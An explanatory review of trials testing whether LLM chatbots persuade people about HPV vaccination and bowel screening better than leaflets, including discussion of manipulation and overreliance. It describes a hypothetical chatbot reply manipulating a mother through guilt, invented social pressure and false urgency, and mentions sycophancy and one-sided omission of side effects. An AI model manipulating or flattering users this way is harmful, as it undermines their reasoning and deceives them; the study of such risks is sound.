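# Persuasion, manipulation and overreliance when chatbots give health messages

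## Health messages, chatbots and how persuasion is measured

Health agencies, doctors and charities spend much of their effort persuading people, for example to vaccinate a child, stop smoking or attend cancer screening. They have mostly relied on mass messaging, giving everyone the same leaflet, advertisement, web page or reminder. A chatbot built on a large language model (LLM), a system trained on large amounts of text that writes a reply to whatever a person types, can instead discuss each person's own doubts. Researchers want to know whether such conversations change health decisions more than a leaflet does, whether the same skill can mislead people, and whether people believe and follow chatbots' advice more than is warranted. This last question is a practical worry now that many people ask chatbots about their health.

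### From leaflets to language models

Personalised health messages are much older than LLMs. Older research calls them "tailored", and *Improving photoprotection in adults with xeroderma pigmentosum*, an account of a sun-protection programme for people with a rare skin disease, notes that the literature often uses "tailoring" and "personalisation" interchangeably. In a typical tailored programme, a person fills in a questionnaire and software selects prewritten paragraphs that fit the answers. For example, a smoker who has never tried to quit and one who relapsed last month get different letters. But if the letter doesn't address what worries the smoker, they can't ask it questions.

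Tailoring health messages produced small gains on average. *Does tailoring matter?* (Noar and colleagues, 2007) pooled 57 studies of tailored print materials, with 58,454 participants, and found an effect on health behaviour of r = 0.074 (a correlation), which corresponds to a Cohen's d of about 0.15. Cohen's d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, and researchers usually call 0.2 small. Tailored websites had a similar average advantage across 40 studies with 20,180 participants, with d = 0.14 at the end of the programme and 0.16 at a later follow-up. Krebs, Prochaska and Rossi pooled 88 studies of computer-tailored messages in 2010, and *Addressing Cancer Screening Disparities in Little Haiti, Miami, USA* gives their result for breast screening. Of those who received tailored messages, 56% kept up regular mammograms, against 50% of the comparison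 groups, a gain that is worthwhile if the messages are cheap. In six of the 23 studies reviewed in *Preventing the Obesity Epidemic by Second Generation Tailored Health Communication*, the tailored version worked no better than the untailored one.

People can ask a chatbot follow-up questions about a health message. Joseph Weizenbaum wrote the first chatbot, ELIZA, in the mid-1960s. It imitated a psychotherapist by matching what the user typed to replies fixed in advance. Chatbots that follow a script and don't compose their own replies are called rule-based, and they were still the most common kind in health care when the COVID-19 vaccines arrived. In *Conversational AI and Vaccine Communication*, Passanante, Pertwee and colleagues (2023) looked for every evaluation of a vaccine chatbot published before August 2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out. They found seven papers on six chatbots,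 only one of which could generate its own sentences. Two of the six were not really chatbots, because a hidden human operator controlled the replies while participants believed they were dealing with a machine.

Of the studies Passanante and colleagues reviewed, all those that measured attitudes or intentions found a change in favour of vaccination, and none found that people became more opposed to it. But the evidence was limited. Only one chatbot, a scripted one that Altay and colleagues tested on 701 people in France, had been evaluated in a randomised controlled trial. The median study had 142 participants, some had no control group, and all relied on users' own reports, collected within days or at most a few weeks. None reported costs, so it was unclear whether a chatbot was worth building instead of a web page.

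An LLM chatbot generates a new reply to each message. The organisation that runs it steers it with a system prompt, a set of instructions that the user usually cannot see, but does not write the replies itself. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, argue that this creates a new kind of risk. The system can adjust its approach to what the person has just typed, and over a long exchange it can shift someone's view in steps too small to notice. No human reviews most of the conversations, and a health agency cannot have a doctor check them in advance as it can with a leaflet.

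### Honest persuasion and manipulation

In this field, persuasion is a neutral term for any attempt to change a person's beliefs or behaviour through communication. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, divides persuasion according to how it works. Rational persuasion offers relevant facts and sound reasons, and it succeeds only if these survive the person's own scrutiny. Manipulation bypasses or weakens the person's capacity to reason. Deception, the deliberate causing of a false belief, is one form of manipulation. Coercion is separate because it forcibly narrows a person's choices.

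In an invented example, a mother tells a chatbot that she may skip the HPV vaccine for her 12-year-old daughter because the girl is years away from having sex. (HPV is a virus that can cause cervical and other cancers.) An honest reply would explain that the vaccine is given early because it prevents infections but does not clear existing ones. It would add that a sore arm is common and that some teenagers faint after an injection, suggest that she tell a nurse about any past allergic reactions, and leave the decision to her. A manipulative reply could push her towards the same appointment. It might tell her that a loving mother would not hesitate, that every other girl in the class has already had the injection, and that the clinic has only two places left this week. The first claim would make her feel guilty without giving her a reason to vaccinate, and the chatbot doesn't know whether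 the other two are true.

Few real messages are this clear. El-Sayed and colleagues point out that a fitness coach may cite good evidence for exercise and shame the client's body in the same session. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), revised in March 2026, discusses a surgeon who knows that patients more readily accept an operation with a 90% survival rate than one with a 10% fatality rate. Both figures state the same fact, and the surgeon has to put one of them first. Philosophers have not settled whether it is manipulation to pick the one that gets the patient to agree, and they also disagree about what manipulation is in general. One influential account defines it as hidden influence, which fits the surgeon's case fairly well but doesn't easily cover nagging and guilt trips, since the victim usually notices both.

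Researchers who test chatbots need something they can count, so they look for recognisable manipulative tactics, or cues, such as an appeal to guilt or false urgency. A cue is evidence of attempted manipulation, but it does not prove that the reader stopped thinking. Many definitions of manipulation also require intent, which is awkward to attribute to a program. El-Sayed and colleagues avoid this problem by defining manipulative output by its likely effect on a person's decision-making, regardless of intent.

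Persuasion can cause harm through its process or its outcome. Akbulut and colleagues argue that manipulation always does some harm as a process because it fails to respect the person's ability to deliberate, whether or not it leads to a worse choice. The mother who books the injection out of guilt has probably made a good choice for her daughter, but the chatbot has still wronged the mother. Good arguments can also lead to a harmful outcome. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of someone who is persuaded by such arguments to serve a child a nutritious meal, with no way of knowing that the child is allergic to an ingredient. A trial therefore can't detect harm from the process by only counting vaccinations, or harm from the outcome by counting manipulative cues.

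### Trust and overreliance

Trust is a state of mind in which a person is willing to accept what a source says and act on it. Overreliance is the behaviour of accepting a chatbot's answer when it is wrong, or leaving a decision to it when other help is needed. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, stress that the two do not rise and fall together, because people also rely on a system to save time or effort. A questionnaire about trust can therefore mispredict what people do. One parent may trust a chatbot and still ring the nurse, while another who has little faith in it may follow its advice in the middle of the night because their child has a fever and there is nobody else to ask.

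Underreliance, the opposite of overreliance, means ignoring correct advice. A warning that makes people suspicious of everything a chatbot writes could reduce overreliance but increase underreliance, so a study needs to measure both. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or please the user at the expense of accuracy, is a further complication. Ibrahim and colleagues note that people more easily mistake an answer for a definitive one when it matches what they already believed.

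Most studies of overreliance measure only the final decision. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) argues that such measures cannot distinguish people who weighed the advice from people who complied blindly. When the advice is right, both groups reach the same decision, so experimenters usually have to include some wrong advice to detect overreliance.

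### Measuring a change of mind

Trials of health persuasion measure belief, intent or behaviour. Beliefs include how safe people think a vaccine is. Intent is how likely people say they are to act, for example to vaccinate a child within the next 12 months, usually on a scale from 0 to 100. Behaviour is whether the vaccination happens, ideally confirmed by a medical record, and it takes more time and money to measure than the other two. Even beliefs can be hard to change. Parsons, Newby and French (2018), in *Do interventions containing risk messages increase risk appraisal*, pooled trials of messages about the risks of going unvaccinated and found that they shifted people's sense of that risk by only d = 0.16.

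Here is how the d works, with invented numbers. Parents who talked with a chatbot report an average intent of 60 out of 100, and parents in the comparison group report 50. The standard deviation, which describes how widely individual answers spread around the average, is 20. Then

d = (60 − 50) / 20 = 0.5.

Conner and Norman (2025), in *Attitudes, Intentions and Behavior Change*, use the statistician Jacob Cohen's benchmarks, in which a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If the answers follow a bell curve, the average parent in the chatbot group now scores higher than about 69% of the comparison group. The typical gain from tailored print, a d of 0.15, would be 3 points on the same scale. Because d depends on how much the answers vary, the same ten-point gain would give a d of only 0.25 if the standard deviation were 40. It also doesn't show how the gain is distributed. An average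 gain of ten points could mean that every parent moved a little, or that one in five moved by fifty points and the rest didn't move, and those are very different results for a vaccination campaign.

The measured effect of a health message depends heavily on what the comparison group received. A strong control gives that group good existing materials, while a weak one gives it nothing or something irrelevant. *A systematic review of three approaches for constructing physical activity messages* reports that tailored messages led to significantly more exercise in all six studies where the comparison group got no message about exercise, but in only one of the six where it got a generic one. *Effectiveness of Digital Interventions for Reducing Behavioral Risks of Cardiovascular Disease* summarises a meta-analysis by Rooke and colleagues with a similar pattern. Across 34 trials of computer programmes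 to reduce smoking and drinking, the effect was d = 0.22 against a placebo and 0.10 against an active alternative. A trial with a weak control can show that a chatbot is better than no message, but most health services already have a leaflet and need to know whether the chatbot is better than that.

The timing of the measurement also matters. Ratings given minutes after a conversation capture the effect when it is freshest, and some participants will have guessed what the researchers hope to hear. In the French trial by Altay and colleagues, the chatbot's advantage may have shrunk over time. Passanante and colleagues report the trial team's guess that the comparison group had meanwhile heard pro-vaccine messages elsewhere. If so, the gap could have narrowed because the comparison group caught up, even if the chatbot's users forgot nothing.

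Dropout can make a useless chatbot look effective. Suppose sixty of a hundred parents are willing to vaccinate, with an intent score of 70, and forty are reluctant, with a score of 20, so the average is 50. They all start talking to a chatbot that changes nobody's mind, but the reluctant forty get annoyed and quit. The sixty who finish average 70, so the chatbot seems to have raised intent by 20 points compared with a group that had no dropouts and averages 50. Researchers usually guard against this by analysing everyone in the group they were randomly assigned to, whether or not they finished. This is far easier when the outcome can be read from a vaccination register than when it requires another questionnaire. Results from people who stay also may not hold for those who leave, which is why *Impact of Educational Level on Study Attrition* compared dropout by level of education across seven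 trials of web-based tailored programmes.

### Why intent may not become action

Many trials measure only intent, since it is easy to ask about. Webb and Sheeran's *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (2006) combined 47 experiments that raised people's intentions and then measured their behaviour. An average rise in intent of d = 0.66 led to a change in behaviour of d = 0.36, a little over half as large. The gap can be wider for exercise. Conner and Norman cite a later meta-analysis of 11 experiments in which a rise in intent of 0.45 led to a change in behaviour of 0.15. Intent is still worth measuring, because the experiments in the 2006 data that raised it most also tended to change behaviour most, with a correlation of 0.57.

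The shortfall comes mainly from people who intend to act but don't. Sheeran and Webb (2016) give several reasons for this in *The Intention–Behavior Gap*. One is forgetting. In one experiment, 8% of healthy young participants failed to carry out an intended action after a delay of five seconds, and 24% failed when their attention was divided. People also miss opportunities that are brief or have a deadline, skip preparatory steps (for a vaccine, perhaps booking the appointment or arranging time off work), or have second thoughts at the last moment. A conversation about vaccine safety may help with second thoughts, but it does little to help people get time off work. Conner and Norman add that intentions predict health behaviour less well among people in deprived circumstances, possibly because the same act takes them more effort.

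Vaccination research found a gap between intentions and behaviour before anyone tried LLMs. *Financial Incentives and Other Nudges Do Not Increase COVID-19 Vaccinations* (Chang, Jacobson and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomised trial that followed vaccine-hesitant people for 30 days. The messages raised intentions, but no intervention raised the overall vaccination rate, and payments and negative messages lowered it among some subgroups. According to Medical Xpress' *Traditional incentives don't offset COVID* (2022), a 10% increase in intentions in that trial went with an increase of only 1.5% in vaccinations.

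*Video-based messages to reduce COVID-19 vaccine hesitancy and nudge vaccination intentions* describes a similar result from Dai and colleagues. A two-minute video raised people's intentions to get vaccinated, but adding it to a text-message reminder did not increase uptake beyond the reminder alone. This may be partly because only 21% of the people in the field trial chose to watch the video.

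## Online trials that compare chatbots with written health materials

Three online trials, two about the HPV vaccine and one about bowel cancer screening, have compared an LLM chatbot with the written material that a health service would otherwise use. In all three, people who talked with a chatbot became more willing to go ahead with vaccination or screening than people who got no relevant message. The chatbot did better than the usual material on only one outcome, willingness to take a stool test, and a single page of AI-written text also did better than the usual material on that outcome.

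Most earlier trials used an easier comparison. Sharath Chandra Guntuku, senior author of one of the HPV trials, told Scheffler in *Testing AI Against Public Health's Existing Tools* that "comparing a chatbot to nothing isn't really a fair test".

### What each group read or discussed

Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *Conversations with AI Chatbots Increase Short-Term Vaccine Intentions*, studied 1,297 parents in the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada. Each had a child who was old enough for the HPV vaccine but had not received it, or whose vaccination status the parent was unsure of. At least a week before the experiment, the parents put their chance of vaccinating the child within 12 months at 27 out of 100 on average. The delay made it harder for them to remember their first answer and adjust the second one to please the researchers. *JAMA Network Open* published the final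 version of the paper on 8 June 2026, according to Penn LDI's *How the U.S. Can Regulate AI Without Stifling Health Care Innovation*.

The researchers then split the parents at random into four groups of about 324. One group got no message, and another read official web pages about the HPV vaccine. The other two talked with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model instructed to persuade them to vaccinate. In one, the chatbot wrote in its default style, with long replies and bullet points, and in the other it kept its replies short and informal. Both the readers and the chatbot users had to spend at least three minutes on the task. On average, the chatbots wrote 623 words per conversation, about as many as the official pages contained, and the parents typed 67.

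The other, much larger HPV trial, Xu and colleagues' *Personalized AI Dialogues and Parents' HPV Vaccine Intent*, recruited 7,368 Americans in October 2025. They either had unvaccinated children of the right age or had no children yet, and all had rated their intent to vaccinate below 75 out of 100. Some talked with GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, which tried to persuade them. Others read a brochure from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency. The control group talked with GPT-4 Turbo about something unrelated. This is still a weak control, but it rules out the explanation that merely chatting with an AI puts people in an agreeable mood.

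In *Effects of Static and Conversational AI-Generated Messages on Colorectal Cancer Screening Intent*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2025) studied 915 Americans aged 45 to 75 who had never been screened for bowel cancer or were unsure whether they had. Participants rated their chances of having a stool test and a colonoscopy, each within 12 months. A stool test needs only a sample, usually collected at home. For a colonoscopy, the patient empties the bowel with laxatives and a doctor then examines it with a camera.

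This trial is the most informative of the three about conversation itself because it had an extra group. GPT-4.1, released in 2025, wrote each person in that group a single 642-word message. The researchers gave the model seven facts about the reader, such as age, education, political leanings and time since the last doctor's visit, along with the full text of a patient information page from *JAMA*, an American medical journal. Another group read the *JAMA* page, also 642 words long, and the control group read a story of the same length about a cat and a dog in a storm. The chatbot group talked with GPT-4.1, which had the same seven facts and was told to use motivational interviewing, a counselling style that helps people voice their own reasons for change instead of telling them what to do.

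The gains in the table are in points on the 100-point intent scale, compared with the group that got no relevant message.

| Trial | Model | Written material | Control | Time spent | Gain in intent straight afterwards | Later follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sehgal and colleagues, HPV | GPT-4o, in two styles | Official web pages | No message | At least 3 minutes; about 5 with the default chatbot and 4 with the pages | Pages 13.5; default chatbot 12.1; conversational chatbot 8.4 | 15 and 45 days |
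| Xu and colleagues, HPV | GPT-4 Turbo | CDC brochure | Unrelated chat | One brief conversation | For sons: chatbot 9.7, brochure 8.0. For daughters: chatbot 7.7, brochure 5.5 | Measured before and after only |
| Sehgal and colleagues, bowel cancer | GPT-4.1 | *JAMA* patient page | Short story | At least 3 minutes; about 6.5 with the chatbot and 3.5 with the AI message | For stool tests: chatbot 13.8, AI message 12.9, *JAMA* page 7.5. For colonoscopy: neither AI format beat the page | None |

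All three models were several generations old by the end of 2026, so the results may not hold for newer ones.

### HPV vaccination: level with the leaflet

In the trial by Sehgal and colleagues, the official pages had the largest immediate effect on parents' intent (d = 0.53 compared with no message), followed by the default chatbot (0.48) and the conversational one (0.33). The 1.4-point difference between the pages and the default chatbot could easily be due to chance. Its 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true values that fit the data, runs from about 6 points in favour of the pages to about 3 in favour of the chatbot.

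The conversational chatbot did 5 points worse than the official pages. If the two were equally persuasive, chance would produce a gap that large in only about 2 of 100 trials. The researchers had included this version to test whether a natural, informal tone would hold parents' attention better, and they did not expect it to come last. Parents also rated its messages as less effective than the pages. They found the default chatbot more empathetic than the pages and spent over a minute longer with it, but it didn't change their intent any more than the pages did.

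Xu and colleagues found that the chatbot's gain was 1.7 points larger than the brochure's for sons and 2.2 points larger for daughters, but neither difference was statistically significant (p = 0.27 and 0.12). These p-values imply a plausible range of roughly −1 to 5 points for the chatbot's advantage in both cases. The trial had over 7,000 participants, so this is fairly good evidence that GPT-4 Turbo had no large average advantage over the brochure, though a small one remains possible.

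The chatbot and the brochure may have differed in how their gains were spread, which an average doesn't show. The chatbot was significantly more likely than the brochure to produce large increases, such as those of more than 30 points. But the researchers made this comparison after the trial, and trying several cut-offs raises the odds of finding a difference by chance. The finding needs to be tested in a new trial that sets the cut-off in advance.

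*Personalized Dialogues with AI Effectively Address Parents' Concerns about HPV Vaccination*, an earlier version of this study, reported that the chatbot beat the brochure. Sehgal and colleagues list it among their references with an access date of April 2025. Xu's team recruited the 7,368 people six months later, so the new result comes from a new sample. Sehgal and colleagues point out that parents in the earlier experiment spent much longer with the chatbot than with the brochure, so some of the chatbot's apparent advantage may have come from extra time on the subject. They also describe that experiment as a trial of parents, while the new one admitted people without children. Any of these differences could explain the change in results, and so could luck in the first sample. The June 2026 article on Sehgal's trial still cites the older finding as a contrast to its own.

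### Bowel screening: an advantage for stool tests only

In the bowel cancer trial, both AI formats raised intent to take a stool test more than the *JAMA* page did. Compared with the short story, the effect was d = 0.64 for the chatbot, 0.60 for the single AI message and 0.35 for the page. The AI formats' lead over the page was 5 to 6 points. The people who read the page started out less willing than the other groups (28 out of 100, against about 34 in both AI groups), and the main analysis adjusts for this. When Sehgal and colleagues compared each group's change from its own starting point, the lead shrank to between 4 and 5 points.

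For colonoscopy, the AI formats beat the short story but not the *JAMA* page. The researchers suggest that AI persuades best when a decision is unfamiliar and easy to carry out. Many people know little about stool tests, so a good explanation can influence them, but they may already have firm views about colonoscopy's discomfort and inconvenience. This is plausible, but the trial didn't test it directly. Participants also rated 13 possible reasons for avoiding screening, and no format changed those ratings compared with the short story, so the results don't show which worries the AI formats might have eased.

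The AI formats may have done better in the bowel trial partly because the text they were compared with was less persuasive than the official HPV pages. The *JAMA* page summarises official screening recommendations for patients, while the HPV pages were closer to advocacy. For example, the Canadian one tells readers that vaccination is the most effective way to protect themselves against HPV infections. GPT-4.1 was given the *JAMA* page and instructed to write something persuasive. Its message was also easier to read, at about a ninth-grade level compared with nearly eleventh for the *JAMA* page. A health service with a good copywriter might get the same gain without AI, but no group in the trial read a persuasive text written by a human.

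The researchers also counted how many people who started at 50 or below ended above 50. For stool tests, the odds of ending above 50 were 5.3 to 5.4 times as high with the AI formats as with the short story, compared with 2.5 times for the *JAMA* page. For colonoscopy, they were about 4.4 times as high with both AI formats. To illustrate the possible effect across a health system, the researchers assumed that 20% of reluctant adults would move above 50 without any message. Odds 4.4 times as high would then add about 3,200 people for every 10,000 who got a message. This result depends heavily on the 20% assumption. If only 5% would have moved above 50 on their own, the same odds ratio would add about 1,400. Both figures count people who moved a slider on a screen, and the calculation doesn't estimate how many would go for a test.

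### Why "no difference detected" is not "equally good"

The bowel trial found no significant difference between the chatbot and the single AI message, even though people spent three minutes longer with the chatbot and it wrote nearly twice as many words (1,226 on average). The trial may have had too few participants to detect a real difference, so a health service can't conclude from it that the conversation adds nothing. Sehgal and colleagues planned to recruit 1,096 people but stopped at 984 because the panel was running out of adults in the age range who had never been screened.

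To show that two treatments are equivalent, researchers first choose the largest difference they would consider too small to matter, then check whether the data rule out anything larger in either direction. Sehgal and colleagues set this limit at a fifth of a standard deviation, which was 4.3 points for stool tests and 3.4 for colonoscopy. The chatbot and the message would count as equivalent only if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference between them lay within those limits.

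The interval did not stay within the limits for either test. For stool tests, it ran from 3.1 points in favour of the message to 4.8 in favour of the chatbot, so the chatbot could be better by more than the 4.3-point limit. For colonoscopy, it ran from 4.5 points in favour of the message to 1.9 in favour of the chatbot, so the chatbot could be meaningfully worse. The researchers chose the limits after the trial, which weakens the analysis a little, although they still did not show equivalence.

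A chatbot that was more skilled at motivational interviewing might also get better results. According to the team's coding, this one mostly discussed facts and practical details and seldom explored people's values or feelings, which is a large part of the method.

Single messages have the practical advantage that they can be checked for accuracy and reused, even if they are not equivalent to chatbot conversations. Sehgal and colleagues suggest that a health system could generate a library of them for different kinds of patient and use them in letters and patient portals.

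### What remained after 45 days

Only the HPV trial by Sehgal and colleagues followed people after the day of the experiment. At 15 days, parents who had read the official pages scored 6.1 points higher than the no-message group. The conversational chatbot still had a detectable effect of 3.8 points, but the default chatbot's 3.3-point effect could have been due to chance. At 45 days, only the official pages had a detectable effect (5.9 points, d = 0.17).

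Part of the fall from d = 0.53 to 0.17 occurred because parents' answers varied more at follow-up, which makes d smaller for the same difference in points. Measured in points, the pages kept 44% of their initial effect, compared with 31% for the default chatbot and 35% for the conversational one.

The trial found that the CDC web pages still had some effect after 45 days, but it did not establish whether the chatbots did, or whether the pages' effect was larger. At that point the default chatbot's estimated effect was 3.7 points, with a confidence interval from just below zero to 7.5, so it narrowly missed significance. In direct comparisons, the pages led the default chatbot by 2.2 points and the conversational one by 2.9, but either difference could easily be due to chance. These results don't clearly support Guntuku's statement, quoted by Scheffler, that the effect of reading a CDC web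 page "actually lasted longer" than that of a chatbot conversation.

The trial also did not detect a rise in vaccination. By day 45, 82 parents reported that their child had been vaccinated. Compared with the no-message group, the odds of vaccination were 1.57 times as high after the official pages, 1.72 times as high after the default chatbot and 1.14 times as high after the conversational one. These figures are very imprecise because so few vaccinations were reported. For the default chatbot, the data are compatible with anything from slightly lower odds to odds more than three times as high. The trial also fell short of its target of 431 parents per group. It therefore can't rule out a useful effect on vaccination from either the chatbots or the pages.

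Parents showed little sign of acting in other ways. American participants got a link for booking a vaccine appointment, and none of the 202 who had read the official pages clicked it. The chatbot groups did not click significantly more often than the no-message group. The researchers note that getting the vaccine takes an appointment and perhaps a visit to a paediatrician, and that 45 days may be too short for parents to do this.

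The bowel cancer trial measured intent but not behaviour. Sehgal and colleagues defend this measure by citing an English study of another bowel examination, in which 79.9% of 922 people who intended to go attended. This is encouraging, but people whose intent has just risen during a survey may not attend at the same rate.

### People who dropped out

Dropout rates differed between groups within each trial. In Xu and colleagues' trial, 11.9% of the chatbot group and 14.2% of the brochure group dropped out after assignment, compared with 5.1% of the control group. The chatbot and brochure rates do not differ significantly, so dropout is less of a problem when comparing those two groups than when comparing either with the control.

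In the HPV trial by Sehgal and colleagues, the chatbot groups lost a larger share of parents than the group assigned to read official pages. The team had complete data from 930 of the 1,297 parents, including 271 of the 325 assigned to the official pages (83%) and 449 of the 648 assigned to a chatbot (69%). In the no-message group, 210 of the 324 parents had complete data (65%), so many parents were lost even without a chatbot.

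The two common ways of handling missing answers each require an assumption. The main analysis of the HPV trial includes all 1,297 parents and assumes that those who left would have answered like similar parents who stayed. Parents who left were slightly more hesitant about vaccines in general at the start (3.57 against 3.41 on a scale from 0 to 6), but their intent to give the HPV vaccine was about the same. Nobody can check whether the conversation itself made some of them leave. The choice of method made some difference to the results. Neither chatbot had a detectable effect at 15 days when the team analysed only parents who had answered, but the conversational one did in the final analysis.

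Xu and colleagues and the bowel cancer team repeated their analyses assuming that everyone who left had not changed their mind, and the effects were almost the same. This assumption is more cautious, but it would still make a chatbot look more effective than it was if it had annoyed the people who left and made them less willing. Dropout was less of a concern in the bowel cancer trial, where only 5.6% of the chatbot group and 7.3% of the AI message group failed to finish.

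### Accuracy of what the chatbots wrote

A chatbot that matched the leaflet by making things up would do more harm than good. Xu and colleagues used a separate AI model with web search to check all 15,559 factual claims that GPT-4 Turbo made. The average accuracy score was 95.4 out of 100, and 0.4% of the claims, or roughly 60, were judged medically inaccurate. In the other two trials, one clinician reviewed 50 chatbot replies about HPV and two clinicians split 100 AI messages about bowel screening between them. They found no errors.

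These results are good, but the checks had limits. An AI checker may miss the same kinds of errors that the model it checks makes. The 50 HPV replies came only from those that another model had rated as rich in evidence, so the check would have missed errors in vaguer replies. Even in a random sample, finding no errors in 50 replies is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 6%. None of the checks shows whether a conversation was balanced. The researchers had told the models to persuade, and a chatbot can leave out a common side effect without making a false claim.

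### Other trials

Other studies bear on the comparison less directly. *Informational briefing followed by LLM-guided motivational interview increases MMR vaccination intent* reports an online trial from August and September 2025 among American parents who were hesitant about the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. The trial combined an information briefing with a chatbot interview, which may be closer to how a clinic would use a chatbot than comparing the two would be. A University of Maryland team has planned an online comparison of an HPV chatbot with a standard CDC pamphlet. UMIACS, the university's computing institute, describes the chatbot as a way to address concerns that brochures miss. The Chinese school trial in *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake* measured what parents did, but compared the chatbot with usual care.

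### What online panels cannot show

People who join paid survey panels differ from the patients a health service most needs to reach. In the HPV trial by Sehgal and colleagues, 80% of the parents were White, 72% were women, and only 3% said they were not at all familiar with AI. The researchers warn that parents with less digital experience or more entrenched doubts might respond differently. The trial was too small to show whether the chatbot worked better for some groups than for others. The bowel cancer trial, however, found that the chatbot had a larger effect on people with less trust in the CDC, although this was one of many exploratory comparisons. If the finding is right, chatbots could be useful for people whom official leaflets don't reach.

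Panel members may also give the answers they think the researchers want. This probably inflates the gains measured against people who received no message, but it matters less when everyone in the comparison received a persuasive message.

These trials differ from ordinary life mainly because the researchers decided what people would see. Outside a trial, hardly any parent has to spend three minutes reading a vaccine web page, so the HPV and bowel cancer trials may overstate what leaflets achieve. They may also understate what a chatbot could do for someone who opens it with a real question and stays for twenty minutes. Participants chose to spend longer with the chatbots than they had to, but many people would never start the conversation, and researchers can't estimate how many from a panel trial.

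Chatbot messages may reach fewer people outside a survey, as a political experiment illustrates. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), researchers gave people a chatbot that tried to bring up universal basic income and change their minds about it. People could use the chatbot as they liked, and the researchers added suggested topics about money and the economy to its homepage to create more openings. After eight weeks and more than 92,000 conversations, 40% of the people it was meant to persuade had still not encountered the subject. A vaccine chatbot has an easier task in one respect, since people who open it already know what it is for. But it can't help parents who never open it, whereas a reminder letter would still be delivered to them.

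## Field trials that measure vaccination and testing

Several trials have followed people outside survey panels and counted vaccinations, tests or bookings. Most found that more people acted when they had a chatbot, though the comparison group often received little or nothing. Only two of the studies below used an LLM. The others tested scripted chatbots or ones that looked up stored answers. Most of the systems came with practical help such as clinic addresses, booking steps and repeated messages, so it is hard to tell whether people acted because a chatbot persuaded them or because it made vaccination easier to arrange and remember.

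### HPV vaccination in Chinese schools

*A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake* reports the larger of the two LLM studies, a school trial. In early 2024, Hou and colleagues recruited parents at ten middle schools in Shanghai and Anhui Province. Their daughters, mostly aged 12 to 15, had neither received nor booked the HPV vaccine. The researchers randomly assigned 180 whole classes to the chatbot or to usual care, meaning any local promotion of the vaccine already under way.

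The chatbot ran on GPT-4 but drew its answers from a database that public health experts had checked. The database included clinic locations and booking information. Parents could ask an "expert" version, which gave detailed answers with references, or a warmer and simpler "nurse" version. They had access for two weeks, and coordinators sent them the link again every four days.

By the end, 92 of the 1,294 parents analysed in the chatbot group (7.1%) had vaccinated their daughter or booked an appointment, compared with 25 of 1,377 (1.8%) under usual care. That difference of 5.3 percentage points is roughly one extra vaccination or booking for every 19 parents offered the chatbot.

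Most of these were bookings. Only 17 girls in the chatbot group (1.31%) and one in the usual-care group (0.07%) had received a dose. That is about one extra vaccination for every 80 parents offered the chatbot. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but with so few vaccinations the size of the effect is very uncertain.

The researchers had good reason to count bookings. Families in these areas had to pay for the vaccine themselves, at about $48 a dose for the Chinese-made versions and $183 for the imported one, which covers nine types of the virus. Parents preferred the imported vaccine, but it was so scarce that they usually had to wait six months or longer. A two-week trial that counted only injections would have missed almost everyone on the waiting list. But the trial did not establish how many bookings led to an injection, and a longer comparison would have been difficult because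 the usual-care group got the chatbot after the study. *Digital tools to enhance adherence to cervical cancer prevention practices*, a systematic review, cautions that the combined figure reflects intention and initial scheduling, and that a full course takes more than one dose.

Publicity could easily obscure this distinction. *New AI chatbot for parents improves HPV vaccine uptake*, a news story from the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, where some of the researchers work, opens by reporting higher uptake. It later correctly describes the 7.1% and 1.8% as vaccinations "scheduled or received", but omits the 17 and the 1.

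The chatbot had a much larger effect on whether parents sought advice. In the chatbot group, 49.1% consulted a health professional about the vaccine, compared with 17.6% under usual care. They also gained 0.7 points more than the other parents on a ten-point test of knowledge and rumour-spotting. The share willing to vaccinate fell slightly in both groups, from 74.3% to 70.9% with the chatbot and from 72.1% to 68.1% without it. The share with high confidence in the vaccine rose from 61.4% to 66.5% with the chatbot and from 57.8% to 60.3% without it. The differences between the groups in willingness and confidence were not statistically significant.

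### Missing parents and self-reported bookings

Hou and colleagues call their main analysis intention-to-treat, which should include everyone assigned to a group. But it leaves out 633 of the 3,304 parents who joined, mostly because they did not complete the follow-up survey or the researchers could not match their answers to the first one. The losses were almost equal (19.3% of the chatbot group and 19.0% of the usual-care group), so they probably did not create the difference between the groups. If none of the missing parents vaccinated or booked, however, the rates fall to 5.7% in the chatbot group and 1.5% in the usual-care group. It would then take offering the chatbot to about 23 parents to gain one more vaccination or booking, and to about 100 to gain one more vaccination.

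The evidence for bookings is weaker than for vaccinations. The team checked vaccinations against official records but relied on parents' reports for bookings, because there was no unified appointment system. Parents knew whether they had been given a chatbot, and receiving links to it for two weeks may have made some of them more willing to say they had booked.

The team also changed its outcomes. The original protocol treated parents' willingness to vaccinate as a main outcome alongside vaccination and booking. The final version made willingness a secondary outcome and added consultations with health professionals. Willingness later showed no effect, but the dates make it unlikely that the researchers demoted it for that reason. They finalised the protocol in February 2024, after a pilot study but before formal enrolment began on 20 February, and they explain that they had by then secured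 access to vaccination records. They updated the public trial registration only later.

### Older adults and South Asian residents in Hong Kong

The best-controlled vaccination trial, reported by Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) in *A Hybrid Chatbot to Promote Pneumococcal Vaccination Among Older Adults*, tested a simpler chatbot that did not use an LLM. The chatbot combined scripted sessions with a tool that answered questions by matching keywords to stored answers. The researchers recruited 374 people aged 65 or over who had never had the pneumococcal vaccine, which protects against a common cause of pneumonia and is free for that age group in Hong Kong.

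Once a month for four months, the chatbot asked people whether they intended to get the vaccine and how soon. Those who did not intend to get it were shown a video of a doctor explaining the dangers of the disease. Those who intended to get it, but not yet, saw vaccinated older people describe their mild side effects. Those who planned to get it within a month received the locations, hours and contact details of nearby hospitals that offered the vaccine free, and clicked a box to say when and where they would go.

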